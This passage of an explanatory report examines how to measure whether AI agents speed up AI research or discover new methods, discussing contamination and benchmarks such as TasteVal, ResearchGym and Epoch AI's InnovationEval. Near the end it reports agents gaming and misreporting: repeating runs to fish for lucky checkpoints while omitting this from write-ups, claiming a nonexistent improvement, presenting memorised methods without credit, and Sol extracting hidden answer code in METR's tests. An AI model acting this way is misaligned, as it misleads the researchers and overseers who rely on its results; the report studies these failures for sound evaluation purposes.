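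The formula uses the share of hours spent on tasks with a usable published method, whereas the task mix gives their share of the number of tasks. Suppose 40 percent of a laboratory's tasks have such a method, but these take two hours each while the others take six. The tasks with a method then make up 0.8 of every 4.4 hours, or 18 percent. With s = 5, the overall speedup is 1.17, compared with 1.47 if all tasks took equally long.

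The work agents can't do also takes up a larger share of people's time as the rest gets faster. If 60 percent of the work becomes five times faster (f = 0.6, s = 5), the unchanged work grows from 40 percent of working time to 77 percent. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks in its own research to take up a larger share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

### Measurements on real work

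People can avoid most of these problems by measuring agents on real research work. If a method the agent remembers helps a researcher finish a task, nobody needs to decide whether it should count. The baseline is the code the researcher started with. This approach may become more important as ordinary tests get less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities behind faster AI research are also getting harder to measure.

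OpenAI has published the most detailed figures of this kind. For its September report, it used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task in researchers' sessions with coding agents would have taken a person, and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

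In November OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The average combines kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models.

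A success rate is not yet a speedup, but a rough conversion is possible. Suppose researchers hand every task of some kind to an agent and spend a share c of the usual time on instructions and checking. When the agent fails, they do the whole task themselves. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average task takes c + (1 − p) of the usual time, so:

s = 1 ÷ (c + 1 − p)

If c is 0.1, s is about 3.2 for monitoring training runs, 1.6 for two-to-four-hour tasks in general and 1.2 for inference and serving code. If checking the serving code takes 30 percent of the usual time, s drops to 0.95, and researchers would be better off writing the code themselves. These figures are crude. They leave out the benefit of tasks that an agent finishes with a little help, which are common, and of work that a researcher would never have had time for.

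Recall hardly affects these numbers, but the mix of tasks does. The 46 percent applies to tasks that researchers chose to hand over, presumably because they expected an agent to manage them, so agents may be able to do a much smaller share of all research work. Researchers also hand over longer and more complex tasks than they used to, so the success rate may understate how fast agents are improving. High-level planning still makes up a minimal share of what agents write at OpenAI, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

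TasteVal is further from real work, but it compares agents with people more directly. It measures one part of what researchers call taste, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) accept that automating engineering alone could speed up research a lot, but they consider taste especially important because it saves computing time.

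Jaffe and Sherburn separated taste from programming skill by having the model under test only describe experiments in words. A second agent, always Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the result. The experts worked through the same coding agent with the same budget, which was 40 hours on one H100 chip or 120 hours in total, whichever ran out first. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt was the standard for comparison. The main result is a compute multiplier, which is 2 if the expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reaches in 10.

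Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per run. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of their final results relative to the expert's doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, so models have improved much more at matching an expert quickly than at surpassing one.

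The expert comparison deals with recall fairly well, because the experts had read up on the field, the models had their training data, and both could use the web. It doesn't show whether the tasks are typical of real research. Each task has a clear measure of success that takes only minutes to compute, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld that measure on four of the tasks, the multiplier of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and it makes the model look worse than it should because the experts still had the measure.

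A drop of that size would greatly change a forecast. Suppose running experiments takes half of a project's time, and better choices shorten that half by a factor of 2.3. The formula gives an overall speedup of 1.39. If the factor is half as large in messier work, the overall speedup is 1.07.

Forecasts of long-run progress are even more sensitive. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced one forecaster's estimate in the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI development might unfold, with their own trend. The probability that better taste alone would make progress accelerate without limit rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that growth on small, tidy tasks carries over to frontier research and continues. The strongest submissions in their test contained no novel ideas, so the growth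 so far has come from models getting better at tuning and adapting known methods. They warn that growth may slow if further progress depends on new methods.

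## Judging a claim of new discovery

A discovery claim is a claim that AI can find new methods, and "new" can mean two things. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the philosopher Margaret Boden (2009) distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A pupil who works out a textbook proof without help has had an idea that is new only in the first sense. Every historically new idea is also new to its discoverer, so the historical sense is stricter.

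In the optimizer example, there are three possibilities:

| How the agent came by the optimizer | New to the agent? | New to history? |
|---|---|---|
| It met the paper in training and recalled the method | No | No |
| A paper existed, but the agent never met it and worked the method out | Yes | No |
| Nobody had published the method, and the agent worked it out | Yes | Yes, as far as anyone knows |

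Each sense needs its own contamination test. To show that a method is new to the agent, evaluators have to show that the agent was never exposed to the target method, which is the human-made method that the task withholds and compares with the agent's result. This requires knowing what period the training data covers and which pages the agent opened during the test. To show that a method is new to history, someone has to search everything published before the agent's result, including code and forum posts. Such a search can refute the claim but can't fully prove it. Boden's later essay *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010) includes this caveat in its definition, which says that nobody has had the idea before "so far as we know".

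To show that an agent can find methods nobody gave it, the methods only have to be new to the agent. An agent that reinvents a 2025 optimizer from what people knew in 2024 has done much the same thing as the human inventor. Rediscovery is also easier to test, because evaluators know that a solution exists and how good it is, whereas an agent that fails on an open problem may have had nothing to find. But a company that says its AI has advanced the field has to show that the method was new to everyone, and reinventing a published optimizer is no evidence of that.

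An agent could also have encountered a method in training and still work it out independently. Champion's *Strong Novelty Regained* describes a similar problem about evidence in the philosophy of science. Some philosophers hold that a fact supports a theory especially well if the theorist didn't use it to build the theory. Historians can rarely tell which facts a theorist used, so one proposal is to ask which facts the theorist knew, since nobody can use a fact they don't know. Evaluators can likewise require that the agent never encountered the target method. This rule excludes some genuine rediscoveries, but outsiders can check it much more easily than they can check what the agent used.

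### Ingredients and the target method

The main objection is that every discovery combines known parts, so a ban on recall would ban research. The experts' submissions in TasteVal showed that discoveries do combine known parts. Boden treats unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas, such as William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump, as one of the main forms of creativity. Such combinations require a rich store of knowledge, and Boden thought in 2009 that computers were weak at them mainly because they lacked that knowledge. An agent without it would lose much of the ability that the test is supposed to measure.

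A discovery test only has to rule out prior knowledge of the target method. Harvey's knowledge of pumps doesn't diminish his discovery that the heart works as one, though a book that already described the heart as a pump would have. Similarly, an agent may know matrix algebra and every older optimizer, as long as it hasn't encountered the one the task withholds.

Champion similarly argues that a machine learning model can produce a strongly new scientific result even if its designers used existing concepts to build it, for example by labelling the training data. Some philosophers doubt this. Champion's counterexample is a model that predicts where earthquake aftershocks will occur. Its labels record where the ground shook but don't explain how aftershocks relate to the main shock, so the model could still change how scientists think about that relation.

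It can be hard to distinguish the ingredients of a discovery from the target method itself. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes making a model forget a known result and then testing whether it can derive the result again from permitted axioms and tools. The model would have to forget the result, its paraphrases and equivalent formulations, and the intermediate steps that lead to it. A proof checker or a hidden set of tests would then judge the new derivation. Yang reports no experiments, but the proposal illustrates that some ingredients, taken together, amount to the target method. A model that knows all the lemmas behind a theorem, and knows that they imply it, has little left to discover. One reasonable rule is to count knowledge as an ingredient if the agent still has to take the decisive step itself.

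Yang's definition is stricter and covers any building block that entails the result. Taken literally, it would include the axioms, since they entail every theorem, so someone has to decide where to stop. The results would also be hard to interpret. If the model fails, it may have lost ordinary knowledge along with the target. Yang would check for this damage with unrelated benchmarks, which could easily miss lost knowledge close to the target. If the model succeeds, it may never have fully forgotten the target, since a little further training can often bring back material that seemed forgotten.

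### Hard cases

Suppose the withheld optimizer is an old technique that the agent knows from signal processing. If the paper's contribution was to apply the technique to training language models, knowing the technique isn't contamination, because the agent still has to think of applying it there. Having seen a forum post that suggests this use would be contamination, even if nobody had tried it. If the use is obvious, the agent's result may be uncontaminated and still show very little about its research ability. Boden mentions an AI program whose chip design won a patent, which requires that an invention not be obvious to "a person skilled in the art". Evaluators could apply the same standard by asking a few experts who haven't seen the paper what they would try first.

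A combination of two known tricks that nobody has published together also passes the test, but such combinations are easy to produce. Thirty tricks make 435 pairs, and an agent that tries enough of them will probably produce something historically new. Boden therefore requires an idea to be valuable as well as new. It also helps to check whether the combination achieves more than the tricks' separate effects would predict. If each trick cuts running time by 10 percent and they don't interact, simply stacking the two published methods cuts it by 19 percent. An agent that gets 30 percent may have found something that neither paper would lead a reader to expect.

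A method counts as contamination even if the agent knows it under another name. If a 2025 paper contains an accidental reinvention of a method from the 1990s, the paper's date doesn't show whether the model knew the method, and a search for the new name won't find the old one. Agents rename methods too. In one set of runs on the same task, agents presented methods called SACL, CoSiLoRA, ELoRA and RS-LoRA. All four added small trainable parts to a model and penalized changes to whatever had mattered for earlier tasks. Evaluators therefore have to compare what the methods do rather than what they are called.

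### Recent papers with the method removed

Those four methods come from Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*. They started with 1,387 papers that major conferences had singled out in 2025 and chose five, on topics from reinforcement learning to splitting materials-science text into tokens. They removed each paper's method from its code and kept the data, the baselines and the scoring scripts. When they put the methods back, they roughly reproduced the published scores. The five resulting tasks have 39 sub-tasks, mostly different datasets or settings.

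An agent running GPT-5 tried each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It beat the strongest baseline in one run out of 15 and completed 26.5 percent of the sub-tasks on average. Extending the best run on each task by another 12 hours and $10 didn't improve the results.

GPT-5's knowledge cutoff is September 30, 2024, and all five papers came out later, though first drafts of two went online only about three weeks after the cutoff. Garikaparthi and colleagues also limited web search to material from before October 2024 and blocked 160 addresses connected to the papers. They designed their selection rule for the models of August 2025, so it offers less assurance for the newer Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which they also tested.

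The task description can also contain hints. In the reinforcement learning task, the agent has to improve how a system reuses its past experience. The description suggests focusing on experiences "at critical decision boundaries", and four of the five methods the researchers examined did so. This hint seems to have influenced the agents, though it doesn't reveal the withheld method, which generates new experiences with a diffusion model.

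The low scores are weaker evidence about discovery than they seem, because an agent that can't implement a method even when someone describes it would fail this test however inventive it was. In a separate set of runs, the researchers told the agent the core idea of the withheld method, and it didn't beat the baselines. On the reinforcement learning task, it understood the idea, but its generator never produced any data, and it scored 71 against the paper's 4,102.

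In the successful run, the agent's task was to identify which parts of a time series led a classifier to its prediction. Most methods measure what raised the score of the predicted class, but the agent's measured what put that class ahead of the runner-up. It also averaged over noisy copies of the input, smoothed the result over time and discarded negative contributions.

Garikaparthi and colleagues count this as beating the human solution, but the agent won on only one of two measures. Both track how much the prediction changes when someone masks the data that the method marks as important:

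| Replacement for the masked data | Baseline | Human solution | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average values | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.589 |
| Zeros | 0.573 | 0.602 | 0.525 |

The agent's solution is 7 percent ahead of the human one on the average of the two ratios. Discarding negative contributions also suits this score, so some of the gain may not carry over to other uses.

The agent almost certainly didn't recall the target method. The paper describing that method first appeared in June 2025, eight months after GPT-5's cutoff, and the agent's method works differently. The researchers also searched for earlier versions of the agent's method and found a 2022 paper that explains predictions by contrasting classes, and two papers from late 2025 with nearly the same core idea. The agent made no web searches in that run, so it could not have known about the 2025 papers, but the 2022 paper is old enough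 to have been in its training data. The exact combination seems to be new, but the agent may have recalled the central idea. This is reasonable evidence that the agent can adapt a known idea to a new problem, and much weaker evidence that it can come up with such an idea.

### Questions from unpublished papers

An unpublished paper gives better protection than a recent one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but were not yet public. One question was about the structure of language models' personas and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table differ from what a model expects. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues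 call this a shadow evaluation.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented chips and the open web. The persona paper received a 2 out of 6 and the data paper a 1, both clear rejections. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's collaborators had given a median forecast of a 30 percent chance of a weak accept or better.

The agents did all the engineering themselves, apart from one software bug that the researchers fixed. They failed for other reasons:

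- **Judgment:** They dropped their most ambitious ideas after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five.
- **Response to criticism:** AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the authors later found, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
- **Backtracking:** Neither agent started over. The data agent had ruled out all six of its approaches with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work.
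- **Use of resources:** Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.
- **Instructions:** Both papers exceeded the page limit, which alone would have led NeurIPS to reject them.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. They planned further runs with newer models.

Answer exposure is very unlikely here, because the original papers were neither online nor in the training data. Expert graders can also recognize an old method under a new description. The author who graded the data paper wrote that part of it was "exactly" an earlier group's work, an overlap that a search by name could have missed.

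The overall grade is a poor measure of discovery. The persona paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality, its best category, but only 1 for clarity. Both graders also said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents could not have copied these ideas from the papers, but they may have been the obvious place to start. Anyone using a shadow evaluation to support a discovery claim should look at the originality grade and the written reviews.

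The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two questions are also a very small sample. The questions can't be reused for long, because the persona paper is now public and a future model may learn its findings in training.

### Scoring novelty separately from performance

A method can be new and useless, or useful and old, and a single score hides the difference. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, therefore give each solution two scores:

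performance gain = solution's score − best known score

novelty = distance to the most similar known solution

To measure novelty, GPT-5 compares the agent's method with each collected solution on six aspects, rating each difference from 0 to 4. The novelty score is the average rating for the closest match, rescaled to 0 to 100. Invalid solutions get zero. Zhang and colleagues call a solution a "breakthrough" only if it scores high on both novelty and performance, and they count a very novel solution that performs much worse than known ones as a failure.

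The benchmark has 18 tasks from competitions and classic problems. Three agent systems, all running DeepSeek-v3.1, tried ten of them, with three attempts per task and up to 12 hours per attempt. None beat the best human result on any task, though their average novelty scores ranged from 47 to 57. The highest novelty score, 83, went to a solution that scored 0.09 on a task where the best human result was 99.76. The solution closest to the human record, on a circle-packing problem, had a novelty score of only 25.

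If GPT-5 rates the differences correctly, these novelty scores can be too high relative to the full literature but not too low, because adding a known solution can lower a score but never raise it. Suppose an agent's method differs from the two collected solutions by 2.4 and 3.0 points. Its novelty is the smaller difference divided by 4, or 60 out of 100. If someone finds an old paper whose method differs by only 0.4, the novelty drops to 10. An agent can therefore get a high novelty score by recalling an obscure method missing from the collection. The tasks date from 2018 to 2024, so the models' training data may well have included such methods.

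*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) tested ideas on a much larger scale, without running any code. A language model turned each of 1,214 paper abstracts from the ICLR 2025 conference into a problem statement that left out the solution. Other models then proposed methods in words, without looking anything up, and revised them after criticism. A judge model decided whether each proposal was feasible and complete, whether it matched the human method, and whether it was novel.

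All the models had knowledge cutoffs before the conference's submission deadline, but authors often post papers online before submitting them, so the cutoffs don't rule out that a model saw a paper in training. Some problem statements also gave away part of the answer. Average leakage across all the statements was about 2 on a ten-point scale. One statement asked for a solution that adapts its use of prior information to the local surface, and both proposals that Mishra and colleagues quote for it did roughly that.

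With GPT-OSS-120B as solver, critic and judge, 74 percent of proposals counted as successful under the strict standard. Nineteen percent matched the human method, and 59 percent were "novel and valid". Under the looser standard, 84 percent matched the human method and 74 percent were "novel and valid". These two figures add up to 158 percent, so at least 58 percent of proposals counted as both rediscoveries and novel. The looser "novel" label therefore can't show that a model found something other than the human method.

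The strict figure for novelty depends heavily on the judge. When Mishra and colleagues had Qwen3-235B judge the results instead, the success rate rose to 84 percent and the share of rediscoveries barely changed, at 18 percent, but the share of "novel and valid" proposals fell from 59 to 15 percent. Mishra and colleagues conclude that their main findings hold under either judge, which is fair for the ranking of the models and the rarity of exact rediscovery, but not for how often the models propose something new.

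## One task judged under both claims: Epoch AI's InnovationEval

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has run the same discovery task with agents that knew the target method and agents that didn't. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the results. In the task, called InnovationEval, an agent has to invent a way of training language models that improves on a strong baseline as much as a method that human researchers published in January 2026. No agent managed this, even when it knew the published method. The runs where agents knew the method are useless as evidence that AI can discover such a method, but they are the most informative ones for a speedup claim.

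### The target method

The target method is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026). SDPO is used in post-training, the stage in which developers improve a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. In one common kind of post-training, the model attempts problems that a program can check, such as coding exercises, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

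The usual methods learn little from each attempt, because the checker returns only a number, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Hübotter and colleagues used as their baseline, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets credit for how far it is above or below the group's average:

credit = reward − average reward of the group

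If one attempt in four passes, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt gets a credit of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt gets the same credit. Training therefore discourages every line of a failed program, even if only one character was wrong. If all four attempts fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

SDPO also uses the explanation that often comes with a failure, such as an error message:

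1. The model attempts the problem.
2. The checker returns its feedback. If another attempt at the same problem succeeded, that solution can serve as feedback too.
3. The same model reads the problem again, this time with the feedback, and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token of its first attempt.
4. Training moves the model's ordinary behaviour, without the feedback, toward these revised probabilities.

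Each token now gets its own credit:

credit = log(probability with feedback ÷ probability without feedback)

In one example, the task is to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model's code includes n, and the feedback is that it should not. Suppose the probability of the faulty "+ 1" falls from 0.8 to 0.1 after the feedback. The "+ 1" then gets a credit of about −2.1, while tokens whose probability stays the same get zero.

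Most of the ideas behind the target method were already public. Researchers had trained models to match a stronger model's probabilities token by token, and they knew that a model can often correct a mistake after seeing the error message. The new step was to replace the stronger model with the model that has seen the feedback. Agents trained before January 2026 could know the earlier ideas but not the target method.

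On competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8 percent accuracy and GRPO reached 41.2 percent. On science questions and tool use, where the checker gave no error messages, SDPO reached 70.2 percent and GRPO 66.6 percent. The gain on science and tool use was very uneven. Hübotter and colleagues trained two models on each of five subjects, and after five hours SDPO was ahead in seven of the ten comparisons. Chemistry with Olmo 3, where SDPO scored 80.0 percent and GRPO 56.7 percent, accounts for about 70 percent of the average gain. If an agent's score is measured as a share of SDPO's gain, it could therefore depend a lot on which subjects the evaluators choose.

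### Runs without the paper

Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 a budget of 3,000 GPU-hours each, the equivalent of one chip running for 125 days. Neither model had internet access or had seen the SDPO paper in training. The agents had to come up with an idea, write the code, run the experiments and keep improving the method until they succeeded or gave up. A training run in the SDPO paper's comparison on science and tool use took about six hours on four chips, or 24 GPU-hours. On similar chips, the budget was enough for around 125 such runs, which left a fair amount of room for trial and error.

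On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement over the baseline, but its method made training much slower. Owen and Bye then compared results at similar training times and counted only the part of Sol's method that followed the task's rules, which reduced the figure to 15 percent. SDPO gained 7.6 points on the programming problems, so 15 percent of its improvement is about 1.1 points. Even this gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol copied. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the agent claimed one.

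### Runs with the paper

The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch had finished the study. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorized its details.

Astra got the highest score of any agent by building on a partial version of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO or say that it had started from existing work, but it had searched the code it was given for "SDPO", a name it would have had no reason to know if it had reinvented the method. Owen and Bye believe that memory accounts for most of the score.

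Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. It presented one change as its main novelty, but that change contributed little to its score.

Epoch also gave the paper's text to Fable 5, the older model that had gained nothing on its own, but the model still didn't match SDPO.

### The same runs under each claim

| Run | Result | Evidence on discovery | Evidence on speedup |
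|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no paper | 15 to 35% of SDPO's gain | Counts: found nothing comparable | Counts: a small gain from older methods |
| Fable 5, no paper | No gain | Counts: found nothing useful | Counts: no gain when working alone |
| GPT-6 Astra, paper probably in training | Highest score, but below SDPO | Excluded: knew the target method | Counts: carried out part of a known method |
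| Fable 5.1, paper probably in training | Abandoned SDPO, stayed below it | Excluded: knew the target method | Counts: couldn't make a known method work |
| Fable 5, given the paper | Below SDPO | Excluded: had the target method | Counts: a full description wasn't enough |

For a discovery claim, only the first two runs count. Sol's knowledge of older methods doesn't disqualify its run, since those methods are ingredients, but a method that mostly repeats them isn't a discovery.

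The excluded runs still affect how much evaluators can learn from the first two, because an agent with a good idea may fail to make it work. Suppose agents can make a good idea work only one time in five. An agent that has the right idea in half its runs would then fail 90 percent of the time, and an agent that never has it would always fail, so a single failed run hardly distinguishes them. If agents could make a good idea work nine times in ten, the first agent would fail only 55 percent of the time, and a failure would be more informative. Agents struggled even with the paper, so their failures without it are weak evidence that they lack ideas. Evaluators can learn more by checking an agent's notes for good ideas that it tried and dropped.

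For a speedup claim, all five runs count, and the last three show that carrying out a known idea is a bottleneck. A forecaster who excluded them as contaminated might assume that agents only need better ideas, which would make the forecast too optimistic.

SDPO doesn't look especially hard to implement. Hübotter and colleagues write that it needs only minor changes to standard training software, and *MulFeRL* (2026) implements it as a comparison for its own method. But some details matter for stable training. For example, the version of the model that sees the feedback should change more slowly than the version in training. If an agent gets such a detail wrong, a good method can look bad, which may have happened to Fable 5.1.

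These failures seem to conflict with the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, where agents did nearly all the engineering themselves but failed at the research. The results are easier to reconcile if carrying out an idea takes more than writing code that runs. When a new training method does badly, someone has to work out whether the cause is a bug, a poor setting or the idea itself. InnovationEval can't measure this judgment separately from programming skill, because one agent does both. Jaffe and Sherburn separated the two in TasteVal by giving all the programming to a fixed second agent. Epoch could do the same in a run where the agent has the paper.

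The speedup reading is also too pessimistic in some ways. Hübotter and colleagues have published their code, and a researcher wanting to use SDPO would start from the code rather than the text. Real agents also usually work with people. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times.

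This was a pilot, and it compared two AI models rather than comparing work done with and without AI. Known tricks are also likely to help with making a script faster. Still, the model that gained nothing when working alone in InnovationEval saved people a lot of time compared with its predecessor. Its InnovationEval result is evidence that it can't yet run this kind of project by itself, which is what Owen and Bye mean when they conclude that AI is far from automating AI research. But the result is poor evidence of how much the model helps a researcher.

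### Lucky runs and uncredited sources

Sol and Fable 5 both reported inflated results. When they were making little progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of the model). It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and only for some of the measures, while Sol left them out of its own. The transcripts show that both agents recognized that the repeats would inflate their scores, though Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

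The effect can be large. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. If the target method gains 3.6 points, as SDPO did on science and tool use, an agent that changed nothing would appear to achieve 43 percent of the gain.

Reporting the best result becomes misleading when the new method gets more attempts than the baseline. Hübotter and colleagues also report the highest accuracy that each method reached within the time limit, but they do this for both SDPO and GRPO, so much of the luck cancels out. Evaluators can correct for unequal attempts by running the agent's final method several more times and comparing its average with the baseline's.

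Lucky runs make a score unreliable evidence for both claims, although they aren't contamination, since they involve no prior knowledge. The agent hasn't discovered anything, and a laboratory that adopts the method will get average performance from it rather than its best.

Sol behaved similarly when METR (2026) tested it on software tasks before its release. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's ability depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating attempts. METR also believes that the wording of an evaluation's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate in InnovationEval might change under different instructions.

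Uncredited sources matter more for a discovery claim. The agents described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their reasoning showed that they had built on it. Owen and Bye could read that reasoning, but someone who saw only the write-ups might have credited Sol with an invention, or Astra, whose method was partly SDPO. A discovery test therefore needs the full transcripts, or a reviewer who knows the field well enough to recognize the source.

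For a speedup claim, a method is just as useful without a citation, but people have to spend more time on it. A researcher who doesn't know where a method came from can't look up the best settings or known weaknesses. Owen and Bye also found that they had to check each of the agents' results, and a laboratory would have to do the same. In the earlier formula for handing tasks to agents, this checking is part of c, the share of the usual time that people still spend. If agents succeed half the time, raising c from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the speedup from 1.67 to 1.11.

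### One target and a handful of runs

These results come from one target method and very few runs, so another target could give quite different results. SDPO may be unusually hard to rediscover or to carry out. If the method had needed less delicate training, agents that knew it might have scored much higher, and execution would not have looked like a bottleneck. Owen and Bye plan to repeat the test more widely. They also say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have, so the results may soon be out of date.

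Comparing older and newer models can't show how much memory of the paper helped, because Astra might have beaten Sol even without having seen it. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 166 on Epoch's index of general capability, against 162 for Sol. Programming ability doesn't fully explain the results either, since Fable 5.1, the model that gave up on SDPO, scores higher than Astra on software engineering, 167 to 164.

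Memorization is also inferred from the dates of the training data and how the agents behaved. The evidence that Astra and Fable 5.1 knew of SDPO is strong, but they may have remembered the main idea and forgotten the settings that make it work. Part of what looks like poor execution would then be incomplete recall. The run in which Fable 5 had the full text avoids this problem, so it is the best evidence here that execution is a bottleneck, though it covers only one model.

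Epoch also did not compare the agents with people given the same question and budget. SDPO is a published success, and plenty of human attempts to improve on GRPO have presumably failed. Sol's 15 percent is therefore a share of an unusually good result, and a typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched SDPO either.

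## Measuring how much of a score came from recall

Two of Epoch AI's agents were probably trained on the SDPO paper. That is enough reason to exclude their runs from a discovery claim, but it doesn't show how many points the knowledge added to their scores. Evaluators have other ways to look for recall, such as sorting old results by date or asking experts to search for sources. Each method detects some kinds of recall and misses others, so the right choice depends on the claim.

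### Tasks from before and after the cutoff

The easiest check needs no new runs. Evaluators compare a model's average score on tasks whose solutions appeared before its knowledge cutoff with its average on tasks whose solutions appeared later. If the model does much better on the older tasks, it may be recalling their solutions.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried this on *FIRE-Bench*, a benchmark where agents rediscover findings from machine learning papers. The agent gets a research question, such as how a model's accuracy depends on where in a long text the relevant information sits, but not the paper's experiments or the answer (accuracy is highest when it is at the start or end, and lowest when it is in the middle). The agent designs and runs its own experiments and writes a conclusion, which a language model compares with the paper's findings. The score, from 0 to 100, combines the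 share of the agent's statements that match the paper with the share of the paper's findings that the agent reached. The best of four agents averaged 46.7 on the 30 main tasks.

They used o4-mini (cutoff June 2024) and GPT-5 (cutoff September 2024) for the date comparison. They first grouped the tasks by difficulty, because if the older tasks happened to be easier, higher scores on them would otherwise look like evidence of recall. The table gives average scores, with the number of tasks in brackets.

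| Difficulty | o4-mini, before cutoff | o4-mini, after cutoff | GPT-5, before cutoff | GPT-5, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

GPT-5's average score on the medium tasks falls by 21.4 points after the cutoff, which could reflect contamination or chance. The newer tasks probably aren't just harder, because o4-mini did slightly better on them. But GPT-5's two averages come from only seven and six tasks, and scores vary so much between tasks that the drop is less than twice its standard error. Among six comparisons, one gap of that size could easily arise by chance. On the hard tasks, both models did better after the cutoff. Adding ten tasks from other areas of machine learning changed GPT-5's medium averages to 38.6 and 31.7, which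 removed two-thirds of the gap.

Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that there is no strong sign of contamination, but they don't claim to have ruled it out. The cutoff dates are approximate, outsiders don't know what the training data contained, and the groups of tasks are small. If scores vary by about 20 points from task to task, evaluators need around 63 tasks on each side of the cutoff for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point gap, and no group in the table has more than eight.

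Even with a large benchmark, comparing scores on tasks from before and after the cutoff would detect only some kinds of recall. The comparison can detect answer exposure or knowledge of a target method, because both became public with the paper behind the task, but not recall of older published methods, which the model could have learned in either case. This is acceptable for a speedup claim, where older methods should count anyway. For a discovery claim, the dates are more useful as a filter. Evaluators should drop the tasks from before the cutoff even if the comparison finds no gap, because an average can hide a few targets that the model knew.

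### Disguising the task

Another check is to make the task hard to recognize and run the agent again. OpenAI did this for *MLE-bench* (2024), a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a dataset. Winners often explain their methods on the site, so a model could have read about these methods in training. In an early experiment, an untuned version of GPT-4 could write several more rows of one famous Kaggle dataset when continuing it.

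The researchers first measured how familiar GPT-4o was with each competition. They calculated the average probability that the untuned model gave to each next token in the competition's page and its five most popular discussion posts, which were usually by winners. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have seen in training. GPT-4o's familiarity with a competition did not correlate with its score there.

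They then rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove the competition's name, every mention of Kaggle and any text the agent didn't need. Over ten runs, the agent earned a medal in 8.4 percent of the disguised competitions, compared with 8.5 percent of the originals.

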